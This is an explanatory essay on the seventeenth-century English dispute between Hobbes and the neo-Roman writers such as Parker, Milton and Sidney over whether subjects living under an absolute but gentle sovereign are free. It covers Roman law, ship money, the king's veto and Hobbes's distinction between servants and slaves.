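# Hobbes and the neo-Roman writers on liberty under an absolute sovereign

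## What was the seventeenth-century dispute about?

In the 1640s and 1650s English writers argued over what makes a ruler's subjects free. Thomas Hobbes (1588–1679), the philosopher who wrote *Leviathan*, defended unlimited government. His opponents were a loose succession of lawyers, journalists and politicians, among them Henry Parker, John Milton, Marchamont Nedham, James Harrington and, a generation later, Algernon Sidney. Historians now call them neo-Roman because they took their idea of liberty from Roman law and Roman historians. The argument grew out of a quarrel over the powers of the English crown and continued through a civil war, the execution of Charles I and the eleven years without a king that followed.

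Hobbes and the neo-Roman writers would disagree about whether a slave is free if his master never interferes with him. In a simple case, the law lets the master beat the slave, sell him or lock him up whenever he likes, for any reason or none, but the master never does, and he gives no orders. The slave gets up when he pleases, works at what he pleases, keeps what he earns and dies an old man whom nobody ever hindered.

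Hobbes and the neo-Roman writers disagreed about whether subjects are free under a king who has absolute power but leaves them alone. Such a king may take any subject's land or life, no court can call him to account, and no parliament can overrule him. But he takes nothing and kills nobody, and his subjects farm, trade and marry as they like.

Such a king is an absolute sovereign, meaning a ruler whose power over subjects no law or other body can lawfully limit. An assembly that answers to no one is also an absolute sovereign. The king's power is also arbitrary in the seventeenth-century sense, meaning only that he uses it at his own will (in Latin, his *arbitrium*). In these texts a gentle ruler's power can be as arbitrary as a tyrant's, although today the word suggests caprice or unfairness. Both the master and the king hold what may be called unused power, a power to interfere that they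 do not exercise.

The neo-Roman writers held that neither a slave nor the subjects of an absolute sovereign are free. Sidney wrote in his *Discourses* that liberty "solely consists in an independency upon the Will of another", and a slave depends on his master's will even when the master leaves him alone.

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines a free man as someone who is not hindered from doing what he has the will, strength and wit to do. On this view, subjects are free wherever the sovereign leaves them alone, and his power to interfere does not make them any less free.

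The historian Quentin Skinner introduced the label "neo-Roman", which none of Hobbes's opponents used for themselves, and he has since come to prefer "liberty as independence". "Republican", the obvious alternative, fits badly. The Roman legal texts behind the idea were not principally republican, as the political theorist Cécile Laborde points out in *Liberty, Slavery and Dependency* (2025), and later English writers could put the same idea in monarchist or republican terms. *Conflicting ideas of liberty*, a review of Skinner's latest book in Engelsberg Ideas, likewise counts among the neo-Romans many people who favoured a mixed constitution, in which a king shares power with other bodies. So a writer could hold that dependence on a king's will is slavery and still want a king, provided the law bound him.

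### Free persons and slaves in Roman law

The idea of slavery in this argument comes from the *Digest*, the collection of extracts from older jurists that the emperor Justinian issued in 533. Its first book contains a short law of persons, which begins with the jurist Gaius's main division, that all human beings are either free or slaves. Another jurist, Florentinus, then defines slavery as an institution of the law of nations by which one person comes under the control of another, contrary to nature.

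A few pages later Gaius divides people again, into those who are their own masters (*sui iuris*, literally "of their own right") and those who are in somebody else's power. Slaves are in the second group, since a master has the power of life and death over them and owns whatever they acquire. So are the legitimate children of a Roman citizen, and his sons' children, whatever their age, until he dies or releases them.

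These definitions do not depend on how the master behaves, though Roman law did come to regulate his behaviour. The emperor Antoninus Pius ruled that a man who killed his own slave without cause should suffer the same punishment as one who killed somebody else's. When the slaves of Julius Sabinus fled to the emperor's statue for refuge, Pius told the governor to hear their complaints and, if Sabinus had treated them outrageously, to sell them to someone else on terms that prevented him from ever getting them back. But Pius began the same ruling by insisting that the power of masters must remain unimpaired. A slave with a mild owner and some legal protection against cruelty was still a slave, and the Roman lawyers did not find this puzzling.

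Skinner's 2001 lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty* sets out what English readers concluded from this. If everyone is either bond or free, and a slave is someone under another's dominion, then a free person must be someone under nobody's dominion. They thus derived the definition of liberty from the definition of slavery. But the *Digest* also defines liberty separately. Immediately before he turns to slavery, Florentinus defines liberty as the natural power of doing what one pleases, unless force or law prevents it. Read by itself, that definition is much closer to Hobbes than to his opponents.

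The grown-up son is a second complication. In private law, his father had much the same power over him as a master had over a slave, and owned whatever he earned. Yet the son was a free man and could hold the highest offices in the state. Valentina Arena, in *Arbitrium and potestas in Ancient Rome*, retells a Roman story in which the general Fabius Maximus rides up to his own son, then consul, without dismounting. The consul's attendant orders the old man off his horse, and the father obeys and praises his son. Arena concludes that the opposite of liberty in Roman law was being owned (*dominium*), and that being in someone's power (*potestas*) did not by itself make a person unfree. She adds that early modern writers did not always keep the two apart. A king has his subjects in his power but, on most accounts, does not own them, so anyone who argues that subjects are unfree because slaves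 are has to explain why this difference does not matter.

Arena raises a related doubt about the word *arbitrium*. Classical authors usually used it to mean a decision or judgement. Cicero contrasted the judge, who must award a fixed sum or nothing, with the arbiter, who awards whatever seems fair, and Romans expected an arbiter to use that freedom as a good man would. The word came to mean unchecked will later, but English translators around 1600 were already translating it as "at will and pleasure", so the doubt about its Roman meaning does not extend to the seventeenth-century one.

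These ideas reached English politicians through their own common law and through translations of Roman historians. Henry de Bracton, writing around 1260, defined a slave as someone who lives in subjection to another's dominion, and Sir Edward Coke and his allies in the parliaments of the early Stuart kings quoted him with reverence. Skinner notes that the phrasing comes straight from the *Digest*, a source the common lawyers did their best to ignore. Between 1591 and 1608, Tacitus, Livy and Sallust all appeared in English, most of them for the first time. Livy in particular described whole peoples in the terms used for individuals. In the 1600 translation, a nation with "true libertie" is one that "dependeth not upon the will and pleasure of others".

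### The king's prerogative

The royal prerogative, the powers that the crown could exercise without asking Parliament, gave the Roman distinction its political use. Charles I, who came to the throne in 1625, made heavy use of those powers, forcing his subjects to lend him money and imprisoning people without showing cause. In 1627 a prisoner whom the king had committed by special command asked the judges to release him. According to the *Records of Judicial Cases (1627-38)*, they replied that they could not, but had no doubt he would find mercy if he applied to the king. The judges probably meant to reassure him, but to a neo-Roman reader their reply described the condition of a slave, whose hope depends on his master's temper. Parliament protested against the forced loans and the imprisonments in the Petition of Right of 1628.

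The larger test was ship money, an old levy by which coastal towns paid for ships in wartime. From 1634 Charles collected it in peacetime without Parliament's consent, and he soon extended it to inland counties. According to the *Historical Collections* on British History Online, the writ of August 1635 to landlocked Buckinghamshire required a warship of 450 tons with 180 men, guns, powder, and supplies for twenty-six weeks. John Hampden, a gentleman of the county, refused to pay his share of twenty shillings.

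Oliver St. John, John Hampden's counsel in the ship-money case, conceded in his speech of November 1637 that the king alone judged when the country was in danger, that he commanded its defence and that everyone ought to bear the cost. He disputed only whether the king could, in time of peace, "alter the property of the subject's goods" without consent in Parliament. St. John pointed out that the writ allowed almost seven months for the ship to reach Portsmouth, which left time to seek that consent.

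Everyone knew that the sum at stake in the ship money case was trivial. But one of the judges, Crooke, in his *Argument Concerning Ship Money* of 14 April 1638, called the case the greatest ever argued in that court, because it touched the king's prerogative and the liberties, lands, goods and lives of his subjects. A majority of the judges found for the king. Lord Finch, then a chief justice, went further than the case required. According to the later charges against him, as reproduced by the Linguistic DNA project, he declared that the right to ship money was so inherent in the crown that no Act of Parliament could take it away. A king who holds a power that Parliament cannot remove is, within the scope of that power, an absolute sovereign.

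Henry Parker, a barrister, had his pamphlet *The Case of Shipmoney* ready for the day a new parliament met in November 1640. The tax worried him less than the reasoning that had justified it. If we accept those grounds, he wrote, then "with Ship-money wee grant all besides". He quoted the king's assurance that he had always intended his people to enjoy their property and the liberty of their persons. Without calling the assurance a lie, Parker replied that subjects should look to written laws rather than to "the breasts of Kings themselves", and that no slave or villein (an unfree tenant) could suffer a worse bondage than "to be left meerly to his Lord's absolute discretion".

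The dispute was now about what the king could take rather than what he had taken. Charles was not a kind master, and the tax was real, but Parker's objection would have held even if the king had never collected a penny. Parker did not object to monarchy itself. He praised an English constitution in which "the beame hangs even between the King and the Subject", and said he had no wish to pluck a single flower from the royal garland.

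### War, republic and restoration

In 1640, while members of that spring's short-lived parliament were denouncing the king's attacks on liberty, Hobbes was writing against such critics and privately circulating *The Elements of Law*. By the end of the year he had fled to Paris, afraid that his defence of absolute power had put him in danger, and he stayed there for eleven years. *De Cive* ("On the Citizen"), his Latin revision of the argument, came out in Paris in 1642 and in an enlarged edition in 1647. It contains his first clear definition of liberty, as the absence of impediments to motion. A review of Skinner's work on Hobbes in the London Review of Books sets that definition against the claim that absolute government, merely by existing, makes its subjects slaves.

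Civil war broke out in 1642. Parker's *Observations*, published that year, defended Parliament's right to act against the king for the safety of the people. Parliament's army won, and in January 1649 its leaders had Charles tried and beheaded. A few months later Parliament declared England "a Commonwealth and Free State". In this literature, a free state is a commonwealth whose citizens make their own laws and are subject to no one's arbitrary power.

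The new government needed defenders. Milton, already known as a poet and pamphleteer, justified the king's trial in *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates* (1649) and then wrote for the republic as one of its officials. Nedham, a journalist who had worked for Parliament and then for the king, defended the republic in its weekly newspaper and collected the pieces in *The Excellencie of a Free State* (1656). Harrington's *Oceana*, a detailed constitution for an English republic thinly disguised as fiction, also appeared in 1656.

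Hobbes published *Leviathan* during the same years, in 1651. The London Review of Books quotes his description of it as fighting on behalf of all kings and of all who "under whatever name" hold the rights of kings. The last phrase was useful because it covered Oliver Cromwell, the general who came to dominate the republic, as well as any Stuart. Hobbes came home that year to live under the new government.

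The republic ended when Charles II returned in 1660, but the theory that had defended it survived. Sidney wrote his *Discourses* between about 1681 and 1683, according to Liberty Fund's *Sidney, Filmer & Locke on Monarchical Power*. He was arguing against Sir Robert Filmer, whose *Patriarcha* defended the divine and natural right of kings to absolute rule. The crown had Sidney executed for treason in 1683, and the *Discourses* was not published until 1698. Hobbes had died in 1679, before Sidney wrote it.

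Even Sidney did not object to princes as such. He counted the Swiss, the Dutch and the Venetians among the free nations, although Venice had a duke who held the title of supreme magistrate and in whose name the state made its laws. The duke was himself subject to those laws. Sidney reported that the Venetians had executed several dukes, and nobody else, on a marble gallows at the foot of the stairs in St Mark's Palace.

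## Why did the neo-Roman writers call a subject who is left alone unfree?

The law that bound the dukes of Venice would have gone on binding them through a century in which every one of them behaved well. Sidney and the other neo-Roman writers judged a people's liberty by what its ruler could do. None of them set out the reasoning as a formal proof, but it comes to four steps:

1. Freedom is a status, a person's standing in relation to other people. Counting the things a person is able to do does not settle whether he has it.
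2. Someone who acts only by another's leave does not have that status.
3. The subjects of a ruler whom nothing checks do everything by his leave.
4. So those subjects are unfree, even if he never touches them.

Anyone who accepts the first three statements has to accept the last.

Comparing a prisoner with a slave shows why freedom might be a status. A court has jailed the prisoner for a year, under a law he had a say in making. The slave's master lets him go wherever he likes. The prisoner can do much less than the slave, but his jailer cannot sell him, the court cannot extend his sentence at will, and he will still be a citizen when he is released. On the neo-Roman view, the prisoner is a free man under punishment, and the slave is unfree even while his master leaves him alone. Laws can therefore restrict people without enslaving them. Sidney, in *Discourses Concerning Government*, accordingly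 defines a free man as one who "lives as best pleases himself, under laws made by his own consent".

Someone who acts by another person's leave relies on a permission that the other can withdraw. A slave may walk to market just as a free man does, but only because his master has not forbidden it. Sidney described the subjects of an absolute king in the same way. Filmer had claimed that the greatest liberty in the world was to live under a monarch. In the chapters reprinted under the title *A Response to Filmer*, Sidney answered that such subjects hold everything by "the grace of the Prince, which he may revoke whensoever he pleases". He added that, if Filmer was right, the men who made Magna Carta, the medieval charter of English liberties, should have said that it was in force only so long as it pleased the king. A charter with that clause might protect the same people on a given day, but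 only as a favour from the king.

In the neo-Roman view, a subject who agrees to live under an absolute sovereign is still unfree. Sidney's list of slaves includes people born in a master's house, people bought or captured, and the man who "willingly gives his ear to be nailed to the post". This was the biblical ceremony by which a Hebrew servant chose to stay with his master for life. For Sidney, then, people stay free by consenting to their laws, but someone who consents to a master becomes a slave even if he chose freely.

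A remaining objection is that ruling people is different from owning them. Sidney's answer rests on his definition of a slave as someone who controls neither his own person nor his property and "enjoys all at the will of his Master". He said that the Assyrians, the Medes and the Turks lived in slavery because their princes were masters of their lives and goods. If a ruler may lawfully take both, owning his subjects would give him no further power over them. This reply works well when the ruler's power covers everything. It works less well when, for example, a king can imprison at will but cannot tax, because his subjects depend on him for some things and not for others. Laborde asks whether the Romans' neat division between free and unfree can hold once we accept that dependence comes in degrees.

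### The king's veto

In the 1640s the argument's target was the king's power to veto bills, which people called the "negative voice". A bill became law only if the Lords, the Commons and the king all agreed to it. Early in 1642 Charles refused a bill that would have put the militia under commanders chosen by Parliament, and the two Houses issued it as an ordinance without his assent.

A king's veto illustrates the neo-Roman argument most clearly, because he can use it without taking anyone's land or imprisoning anyone. He can also go years without using it, especially if Parliament learns to send him only bills he will like.

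Parker, in *Observations upon some of his Majesties late Answers and Expresses* (1642), attacked the veto by asking where the king's power came from. Charles had traced it to God and the law, without mentioning any "grant, consent or trust of man". Parker replied that God was no more the author of royal power than of aristocratic power. He argued that kings held their power on trust, and pointed out that the king's own papers kept using the word "trust". In a passage that Distant Reader reproduces, he wrote that it was unnatural for a nation to have to lend its own strength "merely to abet tyranny, and support slavery". He ended by listing what the king's papers implied, which was that Charles claimed a power that owed nothing to consent, was answerable to God and to his other kingdoms but not to England, and stood above Parliament, "and by consequence boundlesse".

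As with ship money, Parker's complaint did not depend on what Charles had done so far. The historian Blair Worden, reviewing Skinner's *Liberty before Liberalism* in the London Review of Books, notes that Parker already seems to equate slavery with subordination to the will of a king who "may" turn on his subjects. The Levellers, a radical movement in London and the parliamentary army later in the decade, applied the same idea directly to the veto. They said that restoring it would "make the safety and freedom of the people to depend on one man's will".

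Milton took up the point in *Eikonoklastes* (1649), his reply to a best-selling book of prayers and self-justification that royalists had published in the dead king's name. The book defended Charles's right to refuse any bill that his reason and conscience rejected. Milton answered that if the king's judgement could overrule the considered advice of the whole Parliament, then one man's will was the law and the nation were slaves. On this argument, a conscientious king with a veto was as much a master as a selfish one, so Milton did not need to show that Charles had refused any particular bill for bad reasons.

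### The gentlest master

Milton had already generalised the argument in *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates*, which was on sale by 13 February 1649, two weeks after the king's death, according to Dawson's essay on the work. Milton's subject was the right to remove a ruler, and he wrote that a people without that right were "no better than slaves and vassals born", living on some other lord's property. He added that the lord's government, "though not illegal, or intolerable, hangs over them as a Lordly scourge". Milton grants that such a government may be lawful and bearable, but he objects that the people still live under the threat of its scourge, or whip.

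Eleven years later, when the country was about to bring back the monarchy, Milton wondered in *The Readie & Easie Way to Establish a Free Commonwealth* (1660) how a nation that called itself free could let any man claim to be its lord. By acknowledging the claim, the people "conclude themselves his servants and his vassals" and so give up their freedom before the new king has given any orders. When the crown controls the judges, even fair treatment in the courts becomes "a gift of royal grace".

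Milton did not deny that a king might put the common good before his own, but he thought such kings rare and said that a wise nation does not commit its whole safety "to fortune". The neo-Roman writers constantly used this argument from risk alongside the argument from status. Filmer had assured his readers that kings, though above the law, would rule by it. Sidney asked how anyone could know that. He saw no resemblance between Moses and Caligula or between David and Domitian, and he noted that the sons of good rulers had often turned out badly despite the best possible teaching. In a passage in the Online Library of Liberty's *Algernon Sidney on how the absolute state treats its people like cattle*, he compared a people under a prince to a herd under a grazier, who may want to manage his animals well but sends them to slaughter "when he finds a good market".

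The argument from risk weakens as the ruler becomes more reliable, and it would have no force against a king who was certain to stay kind. The argument from status would still apply in full to such a king. The neo-Roman writers seldom had reason to distinguish the two arguments, because they did not believe that many absolute rulers had been kind.

Sidney did separate them in one passage of the *Discourses*. He wrote that "the weight of chains, number of stripes, hardness of labour" and other cruelties may make one servitude more miserable than another, but a man who "serves the best and gentlest man in the world" is as surely a slave as a man who serves the worst. Sidney then considered a Roman poet who had told a good emperor that liberty was no more desirable than serving a gentle master. Sidney took this as evidence for his own side, arguing that it would have been a poor compliment unless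 servitude was so great an evil that only a master's virtue could make up for it.

Sidney was even willing to suppose that the poet was right, and that the comforts of life under a good and wise master might "balance the loss of liberty". Liberty would still have been lost, which was enough to refute Filmer's claim that the king's unlimited prerogative existed to preserve it. But if comforts can make up for lost liberty, as Sidney conceded they might, then proving that the subjects of a gentle king are unfree does not prove that they are worse off than free people. Sidney immediately returned to the argument from risk, and said that supporters of absolute monarchy would in practice subject the world to "children, fools, mad or vicious men".

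### Flattery and silence

The neo-Roman writers had another reason to think that subjects under a gentle king were losing something. People who depend on a powerful man, they said, begin to flatter him and keep their opinions to themselves, and they stop attempting anything that might attract his notice.

They learned this from the Roman historians. Sallust wrote that kings suspect good men more than bad ones and find other people's merit alarming, and that Rome grew with astonishing speed once it had got rid of its kings. Tacitus described senators competing to propose ever more degrading honours for the emperor Tiberius, who despised the flattery and would remark in Greek, as he left the senate house, on how ready these men were to be slaves. Tiberius had also used his power against senators by letting treason trials go forward.

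Milton repeated Sallust's remark without naming him, saying that people had "observd of old" how kings distrust those with a reputation for virtue. He dreaded the return of a court and "the perpetual bowings and cringings of an abject people". In a free commonwealth, he wrote, the leading men "walk the streets as other men" and anyone may speak to them as a friend. He thought that monarchs liked their subjects rich enough to fleece, but otherwise "softest, basest, vitiousest, servilest", and sheepish in mind. Sidney wrote that a bad ruler's flatterers come to pass for his friends while he persecutes everyone else. The rest "slide into a blind dependence upon one who has wealth and power", and want only to know his will. Sidney added that such a ruler's most useful servants are the philosophers and clergymen who teach people to approve of this dependence, and that one of them is often worth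 more than a great number of tapsters, buffoons and fiddlers.

Much of this evidence is about rulers who bribe, persecute and corrupt on purpose, so it supports claims about bad kings better than the claim that power alone has these effects. A simpler mechanism would work even under a gentle king. A courtier with an unwelcome opinion thinks about what the king could do to him and says something else. Nobody has censored him, and he may never find out whether the king would have minded. An observer sees a court that agrees with the king and a king who punishes no one, but that may be partly because the courtiers keep their disagreements to themselves.

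This mechanism depends on the courtier's beliefs, so he has to know about the king's power or at least suspect it. Laborde likewise says that the idea of servility explains why "mere awareness of one's subjection" limits a person's freedom, however the master acts. But the claim that dependence is itself unfreedom requires no awareness. Suppose a man grows up on a remote Roman farm believing himself free. In fact his mother was a runaway slave, which in Roman law makes him a slave too, and her owner's heirs could claim him tomorrow. He speaks his mind and makes plans for his old age. His dependence has not damaged his character, but according to the argument from status he is as unfree as any slave in the city.

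The reverse can happen too. A villager with no master may still have the habits of a slave. He may cringe before a magistrate because he wrongly believes that the man can have him flogged at will, when the law forbids it and the courts would enforce the law. So if an absolute king were so mild that his subjects had forgotten to be afraid of him, the complaint about flattery and silence would no longer apply, and only the argument from status would remain. But the complaint does give a reason, which Sidney's concession did not, why people might be worse off under a master who never hurts them.

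The evidence that dependence makes people servile is mixed. Laborde points to the regular revolts of enslaved people, whose "defiant independence" the neo-Roman account ignored. She also thinks the idea did harm, because if long servitude ruins the character, opponents of emancipation can say that slaves are not yet fit to be free. For two centuries people made this argument about Black people and women. Milton came close to it in 1660 when he said that those of his countrymen who wanted the king back deserved "to be forever slaves".

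Milton also thought that servile people produced tyrants. At the start of *The Tenure of Kings and Magistrates*, he says that men who let custom and "blind affections" rule them are "slaves within doors", and that it is no wonder if they support a tyrant. Here a slave is someone ruled by his own passions rather than by a master. Worden warns that these writers also used the word for victims of religious persecution and tenants of ruthless landlords. A writer who calls people slaves is therefore not necessarily making the argument from status.

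### Who should hold the power instead?

If a gentle ruler does not make his subjects free, their freedom requires taking the power away from him. The king must have no veto over laws and no prerogative outside them, and the people must make the laws themselves or through elected representatives. As Worden reads them, even the republic's early defenders could have tolerated a king who only carried out the laws and was wholly subordinate to the legislature.

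Nedham and Milton disagreed about the legislature. In *The Excellencie of a Free State*, Nedham argued that the people are the best guardians of their own liberty and guard it by electing one assembly after another, because a body that never has to leave office develops interests of its own. Milton wanted a Grand Council of the ablest men to control the army, the revenue and the laws. It would "sit perpetual", with new members only when an old one died or was justly accused. As a second-best, he would have let a hundred or so members retire every two or three years. He was writing when most voters seemed to want the king back, which explains some of his distaste for elections.

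Milton's plan fails the test he applied to kings. A people with no regular way of replacing its council is subject to that council's will. Milton answered that the nation would have "so little cause to fear or suspect them" that it ought to beg them to stay. But he was now offering the rulers' virtue as security, which he had refused to accept from a king. In the plan's favor, each county was to become a little commonwealth with judges of its own choosing, so that people would have justice "in thir own hands".

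Nedham's elected assemblies do better, but they face an objection royalists had raised in the first year of the war. Sir John Spelman's 1643 reply to Parker, excerpted on the Linguistic DNA site, held that the Lords and Commons lent a law weight but only the king gave it force. Spelman thought that if the two Houses could legislate without him, a lawful monarchy would become an arbitrary and boundless oligarchy. Parker's *Observations* had tried to answer this in advance. He said that every state has an arbitrary power over itself, just as every man has over himself, and that this power is safe because no man hates himself. Parliament could be trusted with it, in his view, because it was in effect the state.

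That answer works only if the nation agrees on what it wants and members of Parliament want the same thing. A Catholic in Protestant England had no reason to feel he was governing himself when the Commons passed laws against his religion. Laborde counts this among the theory's blind spots. The neo-Roman writers were so intent on escaping a single master that they neglected to explain how citizens could avoid the equally arbitrary will of a majority.

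### Wives, servants and enslaved Africans

The neo-Roman writers also mostly did not extend their remedy to the household, where English law put a wife under her husband's authority and a servant under his master's. Milton wrote in the *Tenure* that a free people dispose of their country "as Maisters of Family in thir own house". His model of independence was a man with a household under him. In 1660 he praised a commonwealth as the "manliest" form of government, and said that people who hand everything over to a king behave "more like boyes under age then men".

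Sidney came closer to the question but avoided it. Filmer had claimed that a servant must obey a master who orders him to stay away from church. Sidney replied that this would give every man "who can give five pounds a year to a servant" a power to overrule God. But he would not discuss whether the master might dismiss or beat the servant for refusing, saying that the question was only what the servant ought to do. A few pages later he gave his own test of servitude, that a man is a slave if he must obey another's commands and depends on his will. He did not apply this test to hired servants. A hired servant, unlike a slave, could leave when his term was up, but until then the test fits him fairly well.

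He also did not apply it to the Africans whom English ships were then carrying to Barbados and Virginia. His examples of enslaved peoples in these chapters are Persians, Medes, Egyptians and Turks.

The four steps are not restricted to propertied Englishmen, as later writers noticed. Milton had declared, in a sentence quoted in Jordon's *'Born to command and not to obey'*, that only a stupid man could deny that all men "were borne free". In 1706 the philosopher Mary Astell asked why, if all men are born free, all women are born slaves. Skinner (2025), in *Liberty as Independence*, connects the idea with later debates about slavery and about limits on the liberty of women. Laborde, responding to that book, agrees that the idea could be used against husbands and employers as well as kings. She adds that the proudly independent citizen depended on the women who raised and fed him. She thinks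 the tradition should have attacked lopsided and arbitrary power, since nobody can live without depending on others.

Laborde's most serious criticism is of the comparison with slavery. She argues that treating dependence as the chief evil of slavery "drastically underestimated the horrors of enslavement". Owners bought, sold and killed enslaved people as things, and stripped them of their families and identities. Dependence on another's will was not the worst of what they suffered. Talk of slaves with benevolent masters was oddly remote from their lives, and Laborde suspects that it helped to keep enslaved people out of view.

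She does not accept the cruder charge that liberty for some has always required slavery for others. Slavery was everywhere in the ancient world, so it would be anachronistic to expect the first theorists of liberty to challenge it. Republics and slave societies have also existed without each other, as in Renaissance Florence and colonial Brazil respectively. From the eighteenth century onwards, believers in liberty as independence were no less likely to support abolition than other theorists, and many of the liberals who attacked them said nothing about the millions then enslaved. These replies show that the theory did not need slavery, but they do not answer her complaint about the comparison.

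Sidney partly answers this. He said that chains and whipping made one servitude worse than another, but his claim was about what makes someone a slave. A person can accept it and still think that cruelty was by far the worst thing about slavery. However, the comparison frightened English readers because they associated slavery with chains and whipping. The example of the gentlest master removes both, yet the word "slave" still carries a horror that the remaining facts may not justify. In the eighteenth century Richard Price, a British supporter of the American colonists, described subjection to Britain as slavery, and his critics ridiculed the idea that a subject of the English crown was anything like a slave.

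## Did Hobbes think that subjects of an absolute sovereign were slaves?

Hobbes did not think that subjects were slaves, but he used the word for far fewer people than the neo-Roman writers did. He defined a slave as a captive whose owner keeps him in chains or in prison. A man whose master lets him get up when he pleases and never gives him an order would be a servant, not a slave. But Hobbes also held that a master has the same rights over his servants as a sovereign has over his subjects. He therefore accepted most of what the neo-Roman writers said about a sovereign's power but disputed what they concluded from it.

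### Promises made from fear

In *Leviathan*, Hobbes describes two ways people come under a sovereign. One is by institution. People without a government each promise all the others to give up the right to govern themselves to a particular man or assembly, on condition that the others do the same. The sovereign makes no promise, so he cannot break the agreement and his subjects cannot depose him for breaking it. Hobbes thought a promise from the sovereign would be useless anyway. If subjects disagreed about whether he had broken it, there would be no judge to decide between them, and they would have to fight.

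The other way is by acquisition, usually conquest. A victorious general has his enemies at his mercy, and they promise to serve him as he pleases as long as he lets them live and leaves their bodies free. Hobbes insisted that the general's right to rule these people comes from their promise, not from his victory. He even explained a parent's rule over a child the same way, presuming that the child agrees to obey whoever fed it when they could have left it to die.

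Hobbes thought that a promise made at sword-point is binding, though most people would disagree. He argued that people who set up a government also act from fear, though they fear one another rather than a conqueror. If fear cancelled promises, nobody in any commonwealth would have a duty to obey. In chapter 14 he says that a prisoner who promises an enemy a ransom for his life must pay it, because he has received his life in return. Even a promise to pay a robber is binding until the civil law releases the victim from it. Hobbes could hold this view because he thought that someone who acts from fear still acts freely, like a man who throws his goods into the sea to save the ship.

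This reply leaves out a difference between the two kinds of fear. A drowning man who promises to pay his rescuer has made a fair bargain. But if the rescuer sank the boat to get the promise, the man surely owes him nothing, and a conqueror is much more like this second rescuer. Hobbes has to say that the conqueror did no wrong by attacking, and he can, because he writes in chapter 13 that nothing can be unjust where people have no common power over them. But anyone who thinks that an unprovoked attack is wrong even without a common power will not agree that the victims must keep their promise.

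### Servants and slaves

Hobbes's distinction between servants and slaves follows from his account of promises. In *The Elements of Law*, Hobbes says that a captive in chains has promised his captor nothing, because a promise needs trust and the chains show that the captor does not trust him. The captive therefore owes no obedience and may free himself by any means. In *Leviathan*, Hobbes adds that the captive may justly kill his master. But if the captive promises not to run away or attack anyone, and his master therefore leaves him unchained, he becomes a servant and does wrong by escaping.

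On Hobbes's account, the Africans held in irons aboard English slave ships, whom Sidney did not discuss, had promised nothing and so could justly have killed the crew. Hobbes did not draw that conclusion in these chapters.

The distinction makes much less difference to the servant. His master has the same rights over him as over the captive in chains, and may call the servant his, as he might any other thing. The master can sell him or leave him to someone in a will. He can also take whatever the servant has, so a servant owns a coat only in the sense that the other servants may not take it.

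The jurists of the *Digest* would have called Hobbes's servant a slave. Hobbes remarked that the Romans used a single word, *servus*, both for captives in chains and for those they trusted to go about freely and even to hold office. The Roman lawyers classed a person as a slave according to who had power over him, whereas Hobbes considered whether he had made a promise. Hobbes's servant is in the same position as the slave Sidney describes, who serves the gentlest of masters, except that Hobbes thinks it would be wrong for the servant to run away.

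Hobbes therefore had to explain how a free subject differs from a servant, and his answer changed from book to book. In the *Elements* he says that people who set up a commonwealth subject themselves as completely as servants do, and that the two are "in equal estate". A man who submits without compulsion calls himself a freeman only because he expects better treatment. His liberty is "a state of better hope", chiefly the hope of an honourable post. In support, Hobbes noted that the Latin word *liberi* means both "children" and "free men", and that nobody in Rome was more exposed to other people's power than a child in his father's family. The adult son who was free and yet in his father's power was an awkward case for the neo-Roman writers, but it supported Hobbes's view.

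In *De Cive*, Hobbes defined liberty as the absence of impediments to motion, so he could say that servants and subjects alike are free unless someone has chained them or locked them up. He thought a servant has no reason to complain of losing his liberty unless he minds being unable to hurt himself. Hobbes still held that free subjects can hold more honourable offices and own more luxuries than servants, and that they serve only the state, whereas a servant also serves a fellow subject. A neo-Roman reader could have accepted this last point but added that a man with only one master is still a slave.

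In *Liberty Exposed*, a review of Skinner's *Hobbes and Republican Liberty*, Springborg (2009) disagrees with Skinner about what changed between the two books by Hobbes. Skinner says that Hobbes first stressed that subjects are scarcely freer than slaves, and later that even slaves are scarcely less free than subjects. (In the second remark, Hobbes was calling free only those *servi*, a Latin word for both servants and slaves, who were not chained or locked up.) Skinner finds the second version reassuring in tone. Springborg thinks that Hobbes was pleased with himself for leaving so little liberty, and notes that each of his books caused more outrage than the one before. Whichever of them is right about the tone, the servant's position is the same in both books, because Hobbes changed the definition of liberty but not the master's powers, which still include selling the servant.

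### Owning what the sovereign does

In *Leviathan* Hobbes gave a new reason why subjects cannot accuse their sovereign of wronging them. When they submit, they authorise him, which means that each subject owns the sovereign's actions as his own. The idea comes from the way agents act for other people. If a merchant gives an agent full power to trade for him, and the agent sells the merchant's warehouse, the merchant has sold it himself. He may think the sale stupid, but he cannot accuse the agent of theft.

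Hobbes used "injury" to mean something done to a person without right, which is different from harm. Nobody can injure himself in this sense, and an agent does no injury to the person on whose authority he acts. Every subject has authorised everything the sovereign does, so the sovereign cannot injure any of them. A rebel whom the king hangs is the author of his own hanging. Hobbes allowed that sovereigns may commit "iniquity, but not injustice". A king who kills a harmless man breaks the law of nature and answers to God for it.

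Hobbes's main example, in the chapter *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, comes from the Bible. King David slept with Bathsheba, the wife of his soldier Uriah. When she became pregnant, David had his general put Uriah where the fighting was worst and then pull the other men back, and Uriah died. Hobbes says that David did no injury to Uriah, because Uriah himself had given David the right to do what he pleased, but that David did injure God, whose subject he was. As evidence Hobbes quotes David's words of repentance, "To thee only have I sinned".

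Hobbes used two examples to show how little the liberty of subjects restricts their sovereign. Subjects are at liberty to do whatever no law forbids, but the sovereign may still kill them for doing it. The Israelite leader Jephthah had vowed to sacrifice whatever first came out of his house to meet him, and his daughter came out. She was at liberty to come out, and in Hobbes's view her father did her no injury by killing her. The citizens of Athens could banish a man for ten years by writing his name on a shell, without accusing him of anything. They banished Aristides because he had a reputation for justice, and Hyperbolus as a joke. Hobbes says that the people had the right to do this, and that an Athenian still had "the liberty to jest, or to be just".

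Parker could have used these cases himself, since they show people whose safety depends on the mood of a king or an assembly. David was not even a bad king by the standards of the time. Sidney later named him as a good one, in contrast to Domitian.

Hobbes's own wording raises a difficulty. In chapter 17, subjects own what the sovereign does "in those things which concern the common peace and safety", but neither peace nor safety required Uriah's death. Hobbes had two answers to this objection. He made the sovereign the judge of what peace requires, and in the next chapter he dropped the qualification and had subjects authorise all the sovereign's actions.

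John Locke, whose *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) also attacked Filmer, denied that anyone could give a ruler such a right. In the chapter *Of Slavery*, he argued that nobody can give another person more power over his life than he has himself. Since a man may not take his own life, he cannot give a king the power to take it. Locke agreed with Hobbes that a slave and his master are still at war, and that an agreement between them ends the slavery, but he thought the agreement could give the master only limited power.

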